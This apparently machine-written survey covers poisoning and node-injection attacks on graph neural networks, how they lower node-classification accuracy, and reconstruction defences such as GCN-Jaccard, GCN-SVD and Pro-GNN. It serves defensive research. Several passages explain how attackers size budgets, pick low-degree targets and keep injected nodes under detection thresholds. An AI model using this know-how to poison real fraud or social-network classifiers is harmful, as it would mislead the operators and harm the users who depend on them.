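# Defending graph neural networks by reconstructing poisoned graphs and combining the reconstructions with attention

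## Graphs, graph neural networks and injected nodes

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that consist of items and the links between them, such as the users of a social network and their friendships, or scientific papers and their citations. The model computes a representation of each item from the item's features and those of its neighbours. Using the links usually makes predictions more accurate, but it also means that an attacker can change the predictions for other people's accounts by adding a few false links or accounts.

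In one group of defences, the defender assumes that part of the graph is false, rebuilds a version that should be closer to the original (a reconstruction), and trains the GNN on it. Some methods rebuild the graph from its existing edges and features. Others use random walks, which are paths that repeatedly step from one node to a randomly chosen neighbour. Some combine several reconstructions with learned weights.

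### Graphs and node classification

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. For a graph with N nodes, the adjacency matrix A is an N × N table. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. The degree of a node is the number of its edges. The feature matrix X has one row of numbers for each node. In a citation network, a paper's row often records which words from a fixed vocabulary appear in the paper.

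The example graph has six genuine nodes. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 belong to class A and form a triangle. Nodes 4, 5 and 6 belong to class B and form another triangle, and an edge joins nodes 3 and 4. Row 3 of the adjacency matrix is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0). Each node has a single feature, which is +1 in class A and −1 in class B. Six of the seven edges join nodes of the same class, so the graph shows homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label or have similar features. Most GNNs depend on homophily.

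Node classification is the task of predicting the class of every node from the labels of a few. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) used only 20 labelled nodes per class for training in its standard experiments, about 5% of the nodes in one of its citation networks. The setting is usually transductive, meaning that during training the model has access to every node's features and edges, including those of the nodes whose labels it must predict.

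### The graph convolutional network

The model that Kipf and Welling introduced, the graph convolutional network (GCN), has since become a standard target for attacks. One layer follows this rule:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

The matrix $H^{(l)}$ holds one representation per node at layer l, and $H^{(0)}$ is the feature matrix X. $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with an extra edge from every node to itself, so that a node's own representation enters its update. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds the degree $\tilde{d}_v$ of each node v, including the extra edge. Multiplying $\tilde{A}$ by $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ on both sides gives the edge between nodes u and v a weight of $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}$, which keeps the sums at a similar scale for nodes with few and with many neighbours. $W^{(l)}$ is a learned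 weight matrix, and σ is an activation function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

For each node, a layer computes a weighted sum of the node's own representation and its neighbours' representations, without checking whether the edges between them are genuine. It then multiplies the sum by a learned matrix and applies the activation function. With two layers, each node receives information from nodes up to two edges away. A final step turns the output into class probabilities, and training adjusts the weight matrices to reduce the error on the labelled nodes.

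### Poisoning and evasion

Attacks differ first in their timing. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the defender trains the model. In an evasion attack, the weights are already fixed and the attacker changes the graph on which the model makes predictions. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, write both as one problem:

$$\min_{\hat{G}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(G')\big)$$

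Here $\hat{G}$ is the attacked graph, the attack loss falls as the model makes more mistakes, and θ* are the weights learned from the graph G′. The formula describes evasion if G′ is the clean graph and poisoning if G′ is the attacked graph. In poisoning, each change the attacker considers alters the weights as well as the input.

*GANI* (2022), which presents a poisoning attack by injected nodes, points out that this makes poisoning the harder problem to solve. Poisoning is no less harmful, however. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the same edge changes on a model with fixed weights and again after retraining. With one changed edge per target, the Nettack attack caused an average of 27.8% of targets to be misclassified before retraining and 32.5% after, across three citation networks and four undefended GNNs.

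Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, examined how poisoning lowers a model's accuracy. They took a citation network, made a number of edge changes equal to a quarter of its edges, and trained one set of weights on the clean graph and another on the poisoned one. The clean-trained weights worked almost as well on the poisoned graph, but the poison-trained weights gave low accuracy even on the clean graph, so repairing the graph after training would not undo this kind of attack.

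Researchers disagree about whether evasion or poisoning is closer to practice. Zheng, Zou and colleagues, in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, test only evasion, arguing that in most real cases the operator has already trained and deployed the model. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, consider it unrealistic to assume that the model's weights stay fixed in the transductive setting, where the nodes under attack are part of the training graph. Sharma, Kukreja and colleagues (2023), in *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning*, add that social and transaction networks keep changing, so their operators retrain often. The answer depends largely on the operator. A bank that retrains a fraud model every week on fresh transactions is much more open to poisoning than one that trains it once on vetted data.

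### Targets, edges and injected nodes

A targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify particular nodes, such as one fraudulent account, while an untargeted attack tries to lower accuracy across the whole graph. A targeted attacker doesn't have to change the target itself, because changes to a neighbour also affect it through the GCN rule.

As for the means, the attacker can modify the existing graph or add to it. Edge modification adds or deletes edges between genuine nodes. Node injection leaves every genuine node and edge as it was and adds false nodes, with features and edges of the attacker's choice. The attacked graph then has this form:

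$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ B^{\top} & C \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{inj}} \end{bmatrix}$$

Block B contains the edges between genuine and injected nodes, block C contains the edges among the injected nodes, and the original A remains unchanged in one corner. A defender who could identify every injected node could recover the original graph by deleting the matching rows and columns. Edge modification can't be undone this way, because a deleted edge leaves no trace in the data.

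Injection is often the more realistic threat because it requires no control over anything that already exists. Sharma and colleagues observe that an attacker has to take over an account to modify a friendship in a social network, whereas creating a fake profile is comparatively easy. Similarly, Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) note in *TDGIA* that an outsider can hardly alter the references of a published paper but can publish fake papers that cite it. Spammers create fake followers to spread false news, and fraudsters post fake reviews, where each review adds a node to a graph of reviews and products.

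This argument is limited because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, a defender who already had the genuine nodes at training time can remember which nodes were there before the false ones arrived. In poisoning, however, the false nodes are already present when training starts, and the defender may have no earlier copy of the graph for comparison.

### The damage in the example graph

Suppose the attacker adds one node, x, to the example graph. In the first placement, x has edges to nodes 1 and 5, one in each class. In the second, it has edges to nodes 1 and 2, both in class A. To keep the arithmetic simple, we replace the GCN layer with a plain average. Each node receives the mean of its own feature and its neighbours' features, and is assigned to class A if the mean is positive or class B if it is negative.

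Without the attack, the average over nodes 1, 2 and 3 is (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1.0. If x has the feature −1, the average falls to (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, and node 1 stays in class A. If x has the feature −5, the average falls to (1 + 1 + 1 − 5) / 4 = −0.5, and node 1 changes class.

| Graph | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| x joined to 1 and 5, feature −1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
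| x joined to 1 and 5, feature −5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| x joined to 1 and 2, feature −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| x joined to 1 and 2, feature −5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

With two edges and a feature of −5, the attacker flips one node in the first placement and two in the second. The edge to node 5 only moves that node further into its own class, but it also gives x a neighbour from class B. The GCN's weighting gives much the same result. With the learned matrix set to 1 and no activation function, node 1 in the first placement moves to 0.5 when x is at −1 and to about −0.65 when x is at −5.

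A second round of averaging spreads the damage to nodes that have no edge to x. In the second placement with x at −5, node 3 has no edge to x and still averages 0.5 after the first round. In the second round, it averages its own 0.5 with the −0.5 at each of nodes 1, 2 and 4. This gives −0.25 instead of the 0.5 it would have in the clean graph, so node 3 changes class too.

The plain average leaves out the learned weights, so it shows only the damage that evasion and poisoning have in common. Poisoning also distorts the weights if node 1 is one of the labelled nodes, because training then pairs an average of −0.5 with the label A and the model adjusts its weights to fit that false pattern.

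### Budgets

An attacker with no limits could destroy any graph, so every experiment sets a budget. For edge modification, the budget usually limits how many edges the attacker may add or delete, and sometimes also how many feature entries it may change. For injection, Zou and colleagues limit the number of injected nodes, the degree of each injected node, and the range of its features.

The example shows why an injection budget needs all three. With one injected node, node 1 changes class only if x is below −3. If injected features must stay within the genuine range of −1 to +1, the attacker needs four injected nodes, giving (3 − 4) / 7 ≈ −0.14. In general, a single injected node can change the class of a node with d neighbours, all of its own class, only if the injected feature's magnitude exceeds d + 1. Nodes with few neighbours are therefore the easiest to flip.

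Limits on features and degree also reflect what a defender would notice. A feature value of −5 among values of +1 and −1 is easy to filter out. In KDD-CUP 2020, a data-mining competition in which teams could inject up to 500 nodes into a citation network, most submitted defences removed nodes with degrees near the permitted maximum of 100. Zou and colleagues therefore limited their own injected nodes to 88 edges each on that dataset. Some later attacks camouflage injected nodes as genuine ones. Robust accuracy, the accuracy of a defended model under attack, means little unless it is reported with the attack and its budget.

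### Standard datasets and test attacks

Most experiments use four citation networks, in which nodes are papers, edges are citations and classes are topics or subject areas. Cora is the smallest and most common test graph. Citeseer is similar in size but has fewer edges per node. PubMed is several times larger and has only three classes. ogbn-arxiv, from the Open Graph Benchmark collection, is larger still, and many attacks and defences are hard to run on a graph of its size. The counts below come from Kipf and Welling for the first three and from Ngo and colleagues for ogbn-arxiv.

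| Count | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 7 | 6 | 3 | 40 |
| Nodes | 2,708 | 3,327 | 19,717 | 169,343 |
| Features per node | 1,433 | 3,703 | 500 | 128 |
| Edges | 5,429 | 4,732 | 44,338 | 1,166,243 |

Papers sometimes use the same name for different graphs. Ngo and colleagues count 5,069 edges in Cora, and several attack papers use a variant, Cora-ML, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. Accuracy figures from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

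Three attacks are often used as tests. Nettack, from Zügner and colleagues, is a targeted attack that changes edges and features. It trains a simplified GCN as a stand-in for the real model, then repeatedly makes the single change that most favours a wrong class for the target. With a budget of the target's degree plus two changes, it cut the share of Cora-ML targets that a retrained GCN classified correctly from 90% to 1%. That budget is large for a node with few edges. When Ngo and colleagues allowed only one changed edge per target on Cora, Nettack caused retrained models to misclassify 33.5% of targets. They also found that undefended models were robust on high-degree nodes, which are under-represented in the usual choice of targets, and they conclude that earlier evaluations overstated the strength of attacks.

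Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann, is an untargeted poisoning attack on edges. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, computes how changing each entry would affect the error after training, and changes one edge at a time. Changes equal to 5% of the edges in Cora-ML raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%. On Citeseer, the same budget made the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignores edges. About 71% of the changes on Cora-ML were new edges between nodes of different classes, like the edge from x to node 1 when x imitates class B.

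TDGIA, an attack by Zou and colleagues, adds false nodes to a graph in batches, favouring targets with few neighbours, and then optimises the false nodes' features within the permitted range. On ogbn-arxiv, 500 injected nodes, about 0.3% of the graph, lowered the weighted average accuracy of seven models from 71.3% to 58.5%, with more robust models given more weight. TDGIA is an evasion attack, so its published figures are for models trained on clean data. To test it against a defence that reconstructs a poisoned graph, an experimenter has to insert the nodes before training and measure the damage again.

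## What it means to recover a clean graph

A defender who repairs a poisoned graph may be trying to recover the original edges, to remove the injected nodes, or only to produce a graph on which a GNN classifies well. These aims are easy to confuse because a perfect repair would achieve all of them. Real repairs are imperfect and can achieve one aim while failing at another.

### Three aims

Let A be the adjacency matrix of the clean graph and $\hat{A}$ the adjacency matrix of the reconstruction.

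- Edge recovery succeeds if $\hat{A}$ and A agree on every pair of genuine nodes. The error is the number of original edges that are missing plus the number of false edges that remain.
- Node removal succeeds if the defender deletes every injected node and no genuine one.
- Useful reconstruction succeeds if a GNN trained on $\hat{A}$ classifies the genuine nodes about as accurately as a GNN trained on A. The two graphs need not resemble each other.

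In the six-node example, an injected node x with the feature −5 and edges to nodes 1 and 2 flipped both to class B. The table compares three repairs of that graph. In the last row, the attacker has also deleted the edge between nodes 1 and 3 and added edges from node 3 to nodes 5 and 6. As before, one round of plain averaging decides each node's class.

| Attack | Repair | Original edges present | x removed | Genuine nodes classified correctly |
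|---|---|---|---|---|
| x added | Delete x | 7 of 7 | Yes | 6 of 6 |
| x added | Cut the edges of x | 7 of 7 | No | 6 of 6 |
| x added | Delete every edge | 0 of 7 | No | 6 of 6 |
| x added, three edges changed | Delete x | 6 of 7, plus 2 false | Yes | 5 of 6 |

Deleting every edge recovers none of the clean graph's edges, but it gives perfect accuracy because each node's own feature already matches its class. In the last row, the defender finds the injected node but still misclassifies node 3, whose average is −0.2.

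Something close to the third repair has happened in practice. The GNNGuard defence gives more weight to edges between similar nodes and prunes edges between dissimilar ones. On Chameleon, a graph in which linked nodes usually belong to different classes, Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard pruned every edge. All the attacks then had a misclassification rate of zero, because they changed only edges and the model no longer used any. That rate counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it doesn't measure overall accuracy, and a classifier that assigned every node to the same class would also have a rate of zero.

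Discarding the graph can be the best choice. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) compared GNNs with a plain neural network that uses only node features. When Nettack poisoned the graph, the plain network beat every GNN on Citeseer and on Snap, a graph of patents. Perfect edge recovery also doesn't guarantee good predictions. On the clean version of FB100, a Facebook friendship network with two classes, a GCN classified only 56% of the target nodes correctly, so even a perfect reconstruction would leave that model only slightly better than chance.

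It is also not always clear what a node's correct class is after an attack. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) generated artificial graphs from known probabilities, which let them compute a node's most likely class before and after a change to its edges. For most nodes, the usual attack budgets allowed many edge changes that altered the most likely class. For example, an attacker with a budget of four edge changes can replace both neighbours of a node with two edges. All the GNNs in the study often kept their old prediction after such changes, which an ordinary robustness test would count as a success. The study covers evasion rather than poisoning, but it suggests that part of a defence's measured gain may come from ignoring the edges instead of repairing them.

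The aim that matters depends on who is using the graph. A social network that wants to close fake accounts needs the defense to remove fake nodes, even if it already classifies genuine users accurately. A historian of science who studies who cited whom needs the edges to be correct. For a fraud classifier, a reconstruction that is useful for classification may be enough.

### A privacy attack with the same name

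"Graph reconstruction" also refers to a privacy attack. *Beyond Homophily* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines this attack as an attempt to infer the secret adjacency matrix a GNN was trained on, which might record who pays whom or who knows whom. The attacker has the trained model and perhaps some node features, labels, internal representations or predictions, and searches for a graph that would produce the same behaviour.

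In that setting, the attacker reconstructs the graph, and the defender trains the model to leak less. If the training graph had been poisoned, a successful privacy attack would recover the poisoned graph, including its false edges. In the defences covered here, the defender already has the poisoned graph and wants to recover the graph as it was before the poisoning.

### The argument for reconstruction

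The case for rebuilding a poisoned graph has four premises:

1. Clean graphs have measurable regularities.
2. Attacks disturb these regularities.
3. The defender can detect the disturbance from the poisoned graph alone.
4. Undoing the disturbance restores accuracy.

Pro-GNN, a method that learns a graph and a classifier together, is built on this argument.

Four regularities come up most often. Homophily is the most important, and Zhu and colleagues found that about 80% of the edges in Cora and PubMed, and 74% in Citeseer, join papers of the same class. Sparsity means that few of the possible edges exist. Clustering means that two neighbours of the same node are often neighbours of each other, and the clustering coefficient measures how often. Low rank means that a few repeated patterns of connection, such as communities, account for most of the adjacency matrix. (The rank of a matrix is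 the number of its rows that are not combinations of other rows.)

None of these properties is universal. Many predator-prey and romantic networks are heterophilous, meaning that linked nodes usually differ. In Snap, which has five classes, only 13% of edges join nodes of the same class, fewer than the 20% that random wiring would give. In FB100 the figure is 53%, close to chance for two classes. Even Cora is only approximately low-rank. For the version with 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, Jin and colleagues measured a rank of 2,192, close to the maximum of 2,485. A defender who relies on low rank therefore assumes that the small patterns left out of the approximation don't matter.

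### How attacks disturb the graph

The evidence that attacks leave a pattern is strong for edge modification on homophilous graphs. Jin and colleagues measured how Metattack altered Cora as its budget grew:

| Budget (share of edges) | Edges added | Edges deleted | Rank | Clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 2,192 | 0.2376 |
| 5% | 226 | 27 | 2,263 | 0.2228 |
| 25% | 981 | 287 | 2,321 | 0.1943 |

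Most of the added edges joined nodes with dissimilar features and different labels, while most of the deleted edges had joined similar nodes. Zhu and colleagues found an even clearer pattern for Nettack. They allowed one change per target and collected 424 successful changes on Cora, PubMed and Citeseer. All but one added an edge, and every one reduced homophily. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Denoising Structure against Adversarial Attacks on Graph Representation Learning*, that attacks which add edges generally join unlike nodes.

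Zhu and colleagues prove why this happens for a simplified two-layer GNN without activation functions. If most of a node's neighbours share its class, the GNN learns to treat neighbours as evidence for that class. A single edge change can then hurt the prediction only by adding contrary evidence or removing supporting evidence, and both reduce homophily. But many changes reduce homophily without making the model misclassify the node.

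On heterophilous graphs the pattern is much weaker. The same analysis implies that an effective attack can instead increase homophily when the target and the node at the other end of the changed edge both have many neighbours. In the experiments, only 50% of Nettack's effective changes on FB100 and 65% on Snap joined nodes whose true classes differed. All of them joined nodes that a GCN trained on the clean graph had assigned to different classes, but a defender whose graph was poisoned before training has no such GCN.

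Other regularities are less dependable. On Polblogs, a network of political blogs, an attack with a 5% budget lowered the clustering coefficient from 0.320 to 0.272, but larger budgets of up to 20% brought it back to 0.288. Attackers can also try to preserve homophily, as *Devil's Hand* (2025) does in an attack on privacy-preserving graph learning.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns edges between genuine nodes. For injected nodes, the best evidence comes from fake accounts on real social networks, which security researchers call Sybils. Many detectors assume that fake accounts link mainly to one another and have few links to real users. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, examined more than 660,000 fake accounts on Renren, then China's largest social network, and found that only 20% had a link to another fake account. The rest were linked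 only to real users. Clustering still distinguished fake accounts to some extent, because their friends were seldom linked to each other. In a checked sample, the average clustering coefficient was 0.0006 for fake accounts and 0.0386 for real ones.

By contrast, *SybilBlind* (Wang, Zhang and Gong, 2018) used a large Twitter dataset in which 85% of the fake accounts belonged to a single connected group and only 1.5% of all links ran between fake and real accounts. A reconstruction method that relies on this separation could work well on that dataset and fail on Renren.

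### Measuring and repairing the damage

A defender can measure a regularity only after the attack. Citeseer's clean clustering coefficient is 0.1711, lower than Cora's after Metattack with a 25% budget, so no fixed threshold could separate clean graphs from poisoned ones. The defender would need to know what was normal for the particular graph. Homophily is even harder to measure because most labels are unknown. The defender has to estimate it from feature similarity, which is unavailable for graphs without features, or from labels predicted by a model that may have learned from poisoned data.

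A measurement over the whole graph also doesn't identify the false edges. Suppose a defender knew every label in Cora and deleted all edges between different classes. The clean graph has about 990 such edges, while Metattack with a 5% budget added 226 edges, so the defender would delete more than four genuine edges for each false one. This would be poor edge recovery, but it might produce an excellent graph for a GCN, which does best when neighbouring nodes share a class.

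Repair restores some, but not all, of the accuracy lost on homophilous graphs. Zhu and colleagues poisoned Cora with Nettack, using a budget equal to each target's degree. An undefended GCN then classified 18% of the targets correctly and GNNGuard 58%, compared with 83% for the GCN on the clean graph. On FB100, where similarity is a poor guide to which edges are genuine, GNNGuard's accuracy fell from 67% on the clean graph to less than 1% under attack.

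A reconstruction can restore a regularity without restoring the original graph, since many different graphs share the same statistics. Gosch and colleagues point out that repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two random edges can rewire the whole graph without changing any node's degree. A reconstruction could also have the right number of edges and a plausible rank while linking the wrong nodes. The four premises support useful reconstruction on homophilous graphs much better than they support edge recovery.

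### Identical graphs with different histories

A better algorithm would remove some of these difficulties, but no algorithm can remove them all. In the example graph, x has the feature −5 and edges to nodes 1 and 2. An attacker may have created x, or x may be a genuine newcomer with unusual interests who befriended nodes 1 and 2. The adjacency matrix, the features and the known labels are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can tell the cases apart from these data alone.

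A deterministic rule that uses only the graph gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a rule that labels x as injected with probability p errs with probability p when x is genuine and 1 − p when x is injected. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. If the defender knows that a fraction π of such nodes are injected, the lowest possible average error is min(π, 1 − π). The defender achieves it by always choosing the likelier history, which misclassifies every node of the rarer kind.

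The same argument applies to an unusual edge between two genuine nodes, so it limits edge recovery as well as node removal. It limits useful reconstruction less, because a defender can cut the edges of x without deciding whether x is genuine and still classify nodes 1 and 2 correctly in both histories.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, describe the same kind of tie in ordinary datasets. If half the data points are false and have the same distribution as the real half, except for a shifted average, nothing in the data identifies the true average. They propose that the learner either return a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to correct, or use a few verified data points to choose one from the list. The number of verified points needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the list's length.

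A graph defender could do something similar by keeping one reconstruction with x and another without it until better information arrives. The guarantees don't carry over directly, because they assume that the genuine data points are independent, and the nodes of a graph are linked. The chosen answer also can't be more accurate than the best candidate on the list. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, so the answer chosen with the verified points was rough too.

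*SybilBlind* addresses a tie of this kind on social networks, where the links may reveal two groups with few connections between them, but not which group is fake. The method labels small random samples of accounts as real or fake, runs a detector on each sample, and combines the results. Wang and colleagues prove that averaging the results gives every account an expected probability of 0.5 of being fake, which is no better than guessing. They break the tie by assuming that fake accounts are the minority and selecting the runs that fit this assumption. On a Twitter dataset of about 8,000 users, the method then ranked a random fake account above a random real one 98% of the time. The assumption is reasonable for Twitter, where one report put fake accounts at 10%, but it came from knowledge about the platform, not from the links.

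### Information from outside the graph

Account age is often the easiest extra information to get. If the operator knows that an attack began in March, accounts and links in a copy of the graph from February are probably genuine. If x joined in April, the copy can't show whether x is genuine, since real people join in April too. An attacker can also plan for age checks. Yu and colleagues (2008), in *SybilGuard*, warn that fake accounts can behave well at first and attack later, so a long good record doesn't prove that an account is genuine.

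A trusted subgraph is a set of nodes and edges that someone has checked. It gives the defender a sample of what is normal in this particular graph, including how often genuine neighbours differ. The checking can take a lot of work. According to Wang and colleagues, some early detectors of fake accounts needed only one verified user but performed poorly, while the more accurate ones needed large labelled sets. People can supply such labels by judging accounts themselves. In *Social Turing Tests*, Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues (2012) showed people real and fake profiles from Facebook and Renren. Experts were consistently close to the best possible accuracy, while paid online workers varied widely. Experts may find today's fake profiles harder to spot.

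Provenance is a record of where a node or edge came from, such as a verified identity, a publisher's record of a paper, or a log of who requested a link. On Renren, the log of friend requests helped distinguish fake accounts from genuine ones. Real users accepted 26% of requests from fake accounts and 79% of requests from genuine users. A refused request leaves no edge, so the adjacency matrix doesn't record it. A simple rule based on acceptance rate, request frequency and clustering correctly identified 98.7% of fake accounts and 99.5% of real ones in a sample of 2,000. Renren used a version of this rule to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.

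Verifying identities would be a more direct way to establish which accounts are real. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, argues that without a central authority to vouch for identities, an attacker can always create false ones, except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination. But even a real person with a verified account can sell links to an attacker, and those links would look the same in the graph as any others.

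## Rebuilding a graph from its edges and node features

A defender who has no account ages, verified nodes or request logs must work from the poisoned graph, its node features and a few labels. The simplest methods edit the graph once and then train an ordinary GCN on it. Pro-GNN instead repairs the graph and trains the GNN at the same time. All of these methods rely on homophily, low rank or both.

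### Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes

GCN-Jaccard deletes every edge whose two nodes have too little in common. For features that are either 0 or 1, *Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022) gives the Jaccard similarity of nodes u and v as:

$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}$$

In a citation network, $M_{11}$ is the number of words that appear in both papers, while $M_{10}$ and $M_{01}$ count the words that appear in only one of them. Two papers with 20 words each have a similarity of 5/35 ≈ 0.14 if they share five words and 1/39 ≈ 0.026 if they share one. The defender deletes the edges that score below a threshold and trains a GCN on the remaining graph.

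Wu, Wang and colleagues proposed this rule in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) after first giving each edge a learnable weight. They suspected that the learnable weights worked because training lowered them for edges between dissimilar nodes. At the target node they examined, every neighbour in the clean graph shared at least one feature with the target, so every edge with zero similarity came from the attack. They therefore dropped the learned weights and deleted dissimilar edges directly, which takes one pass over the edges.

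The thresholds are usually low. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Pro-GNN, tested GCN-Jaccard with values from 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.02, GCN-Jaccard removes the edge between two papers with 20 words each only if they share no words. The rule needs node features, so it can't repair a graph without them, such as Polblogs. For features that aren't 0 or 1, experimenters replace the Jaccard similarity with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two feature vectors.

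Shared words are also an imperfect sign of a shared class. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) found that when attackers design their changes to pass the filter, the changes join nodes of different classes as often as attacks on an undefended GCN do.

### Keeping only the strongest patterns

GCN-SVD ignores the features and uses only the adjacency matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

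$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each product $u_i v_i^{\top}$ is a rank-one matrix, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ measures its strength. The defender keeps the r strongest products, discards the others and trains a GCN on the result. Entezari and colleagues proposed this defence because they found that Nettack mainly changes the small singular values, according to *DeepRobust* (2020), a software library of attacks and defences.

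A graph with two groups of ten nodes shows why this can work. Each node has an edge to itself and to every other node in its group, so two patterns, each with a singular value of 10, describe the whole graph. An attacker then adds one edge between the groups. The two singular values change to 10.1 and 9.9, and two new ones of about 0.9 appear. Keeping only the two strongest patterns reduces the false edge's weight from 1 to 0.19 and leaves every genuine edge within 0.03 of 1. It also puts a weight of about 0.09 on 18 pairs of nodes that had no edge. A genuine edge between the groups would have been reduced to 0.19 as well.

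Real graphs are much less regular. Jin and colleagues tried keeping between 5 and 200 patterns, a small fraction of Cora's rank, so truncation discarded a lot of genuine detail. On the clean graph, GCN-SVD reached 80.6% accuracy, compared with 83.5% for an undefended GCN. *DefenseVGAE* (2020) notes that GCN-SVD doesn't always perform well on clean data.

How much GCN-SVD helps under attack depends on how many edges the attacker changes. When Metattack changed 5% of the edges in Polblogs, GCN-SVD raised accuracy from 73.1% to 89.1%. At 25%, it scored 48.7%, slightly below the undefended GCN. Jin and colleagues attribute this weakness to GCN-SVD having been designed against Nettack, which attacks single targets. An attack that spreads many changes over the whole graph can also alter the strong patterns that GCN-SVD keeps.

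### Adding edges as well as deleting them

GCN-Jaccard can't restore an edge that the attacker deleted. *GRD-GNN* both deletes and adds edges, based on how many neighbours two nodes share and how similar their features are. The reasoning is that false edges tend to join nodes with few common neighbours and dissimilar features. The method's developers report that it outperformed the defences they compared it with on three datasets.

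The six-node example shows why a defender might want both measures. In its most heavily damaged version, the attacker has joined x to nodes 1 and 2, deleted the edge between nodes 1 and 3, and added edges from node 3 to nodes 5 and 6. Nodes 1 and 3 still share node 2 as a neighbour and have the same feature, so a rule of this kind could restore their edge. But nodes 3 and 5 now share two neighbours, nodes 4 and 6, because node 3 is connected to the whole of the other triangle. Common neighbours alone would therefore favour the false edge between nodes 3 and 5 over the missing genuine edge, while the features would favour the genuine one.

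The combination can also fail on genuine edges. In the clean graph, the edge between nodes 3 and 4 looks false on both measures because the nodes belong to different classes and have no common neighbour.

### How Pro-GNN rebuilds the graph

Pro-GNN replaces these separate rules with a single optimisation problem. It looks for a new adjacency matrix S and GNN weights θ that minimise the following sum:

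$$\|A - S\|_F^2 + \alpha\|S\|_1 + \beta\|S\|_* + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}\hat{L}X) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}}(\theta, S, X, Y_L)$$

Here A is the poisoned adjacency matrix and $Y_L$ contains the known labels. S must be symmetric, and its entries can take any value from 0 to 1, so the method can weaken an edge without deleting it. The coefficients α, β, λ and γ weight the terms after the first.

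- **Closeness to the given graph.** $\|A - S\|_F^2$ adds up the squared differences between the entries of A and S. It reflects the assumption that the attacker changed only a small part of the graph.
- **Sparsity.** $\|S\|_1$ adds up the sizes of all the entries, so every unit of edge weight has a cost.
- **Low rank.** $\|S\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Minimising it shrinks all of them and removes the weakest.
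- **Feature smoothness.** The trace term equals $\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,(x_i/\sqrt{k_i} - x_j/\sqrt{k_j})^2$, where $x_i$ is the feature vector of node i and $k_i$ the total weight of its edges. An edge between nodes with very different features costs more than an edge between similar ones.
- **Classification loss.** $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}}$ is the GNN's error on the labelled nodes. It favours a graph on which the classifier works well, even if another graph fits the other terms slightly better.

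Optimising S and θ at the same time is difficult, so the algorithm alternates between them. It starts with S equal to the poisoned graph and random weights, and then repeats these steps:

1. Hold θ fixed and move S a small step in the direction that reduces the closeness, smoothness and classification terms.
2. Subtract a small amount from every singular value of S and set any negative results to zero.
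3. Subtract a small amount from every entry of S in the same way.
4. Average S with its transpose to make it symmetric, and cut off any entries below 0 or above 1.
5. Hold S fixed and train the GNN on it for a few steps.

Steps 2 and 3 handle the rank and sparsity terms separately because neither term is differentiable everywhere. At the end, the defender has a reconstructed graph and a GNN trained on it.

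### The calculation for one edge

A single edge shows what the closeness, sparsity and smoothness terms do together. We leave out the rank and classification terms and the scaling by degree. Let s be the weight of an edge that is present in the poisoned graph, and d the squared difference between the features of its two nodes. The defender then minimises:

$$(1 - s)^2 + (a + b\,d)\,s$$

The constant a sets the penalty for any edge, and b sets the extra penalty for a difference in features. Setting the derivative to zero gives $s = 1 - (a + bd)/2$, or zero if this value is negative. The table uses a = 0.2.

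| Edge | d | Weight if b = 1 | Weight if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, between similar nodes | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| False, between dissimilar nodes | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Genuine, between dissimilar nodes | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
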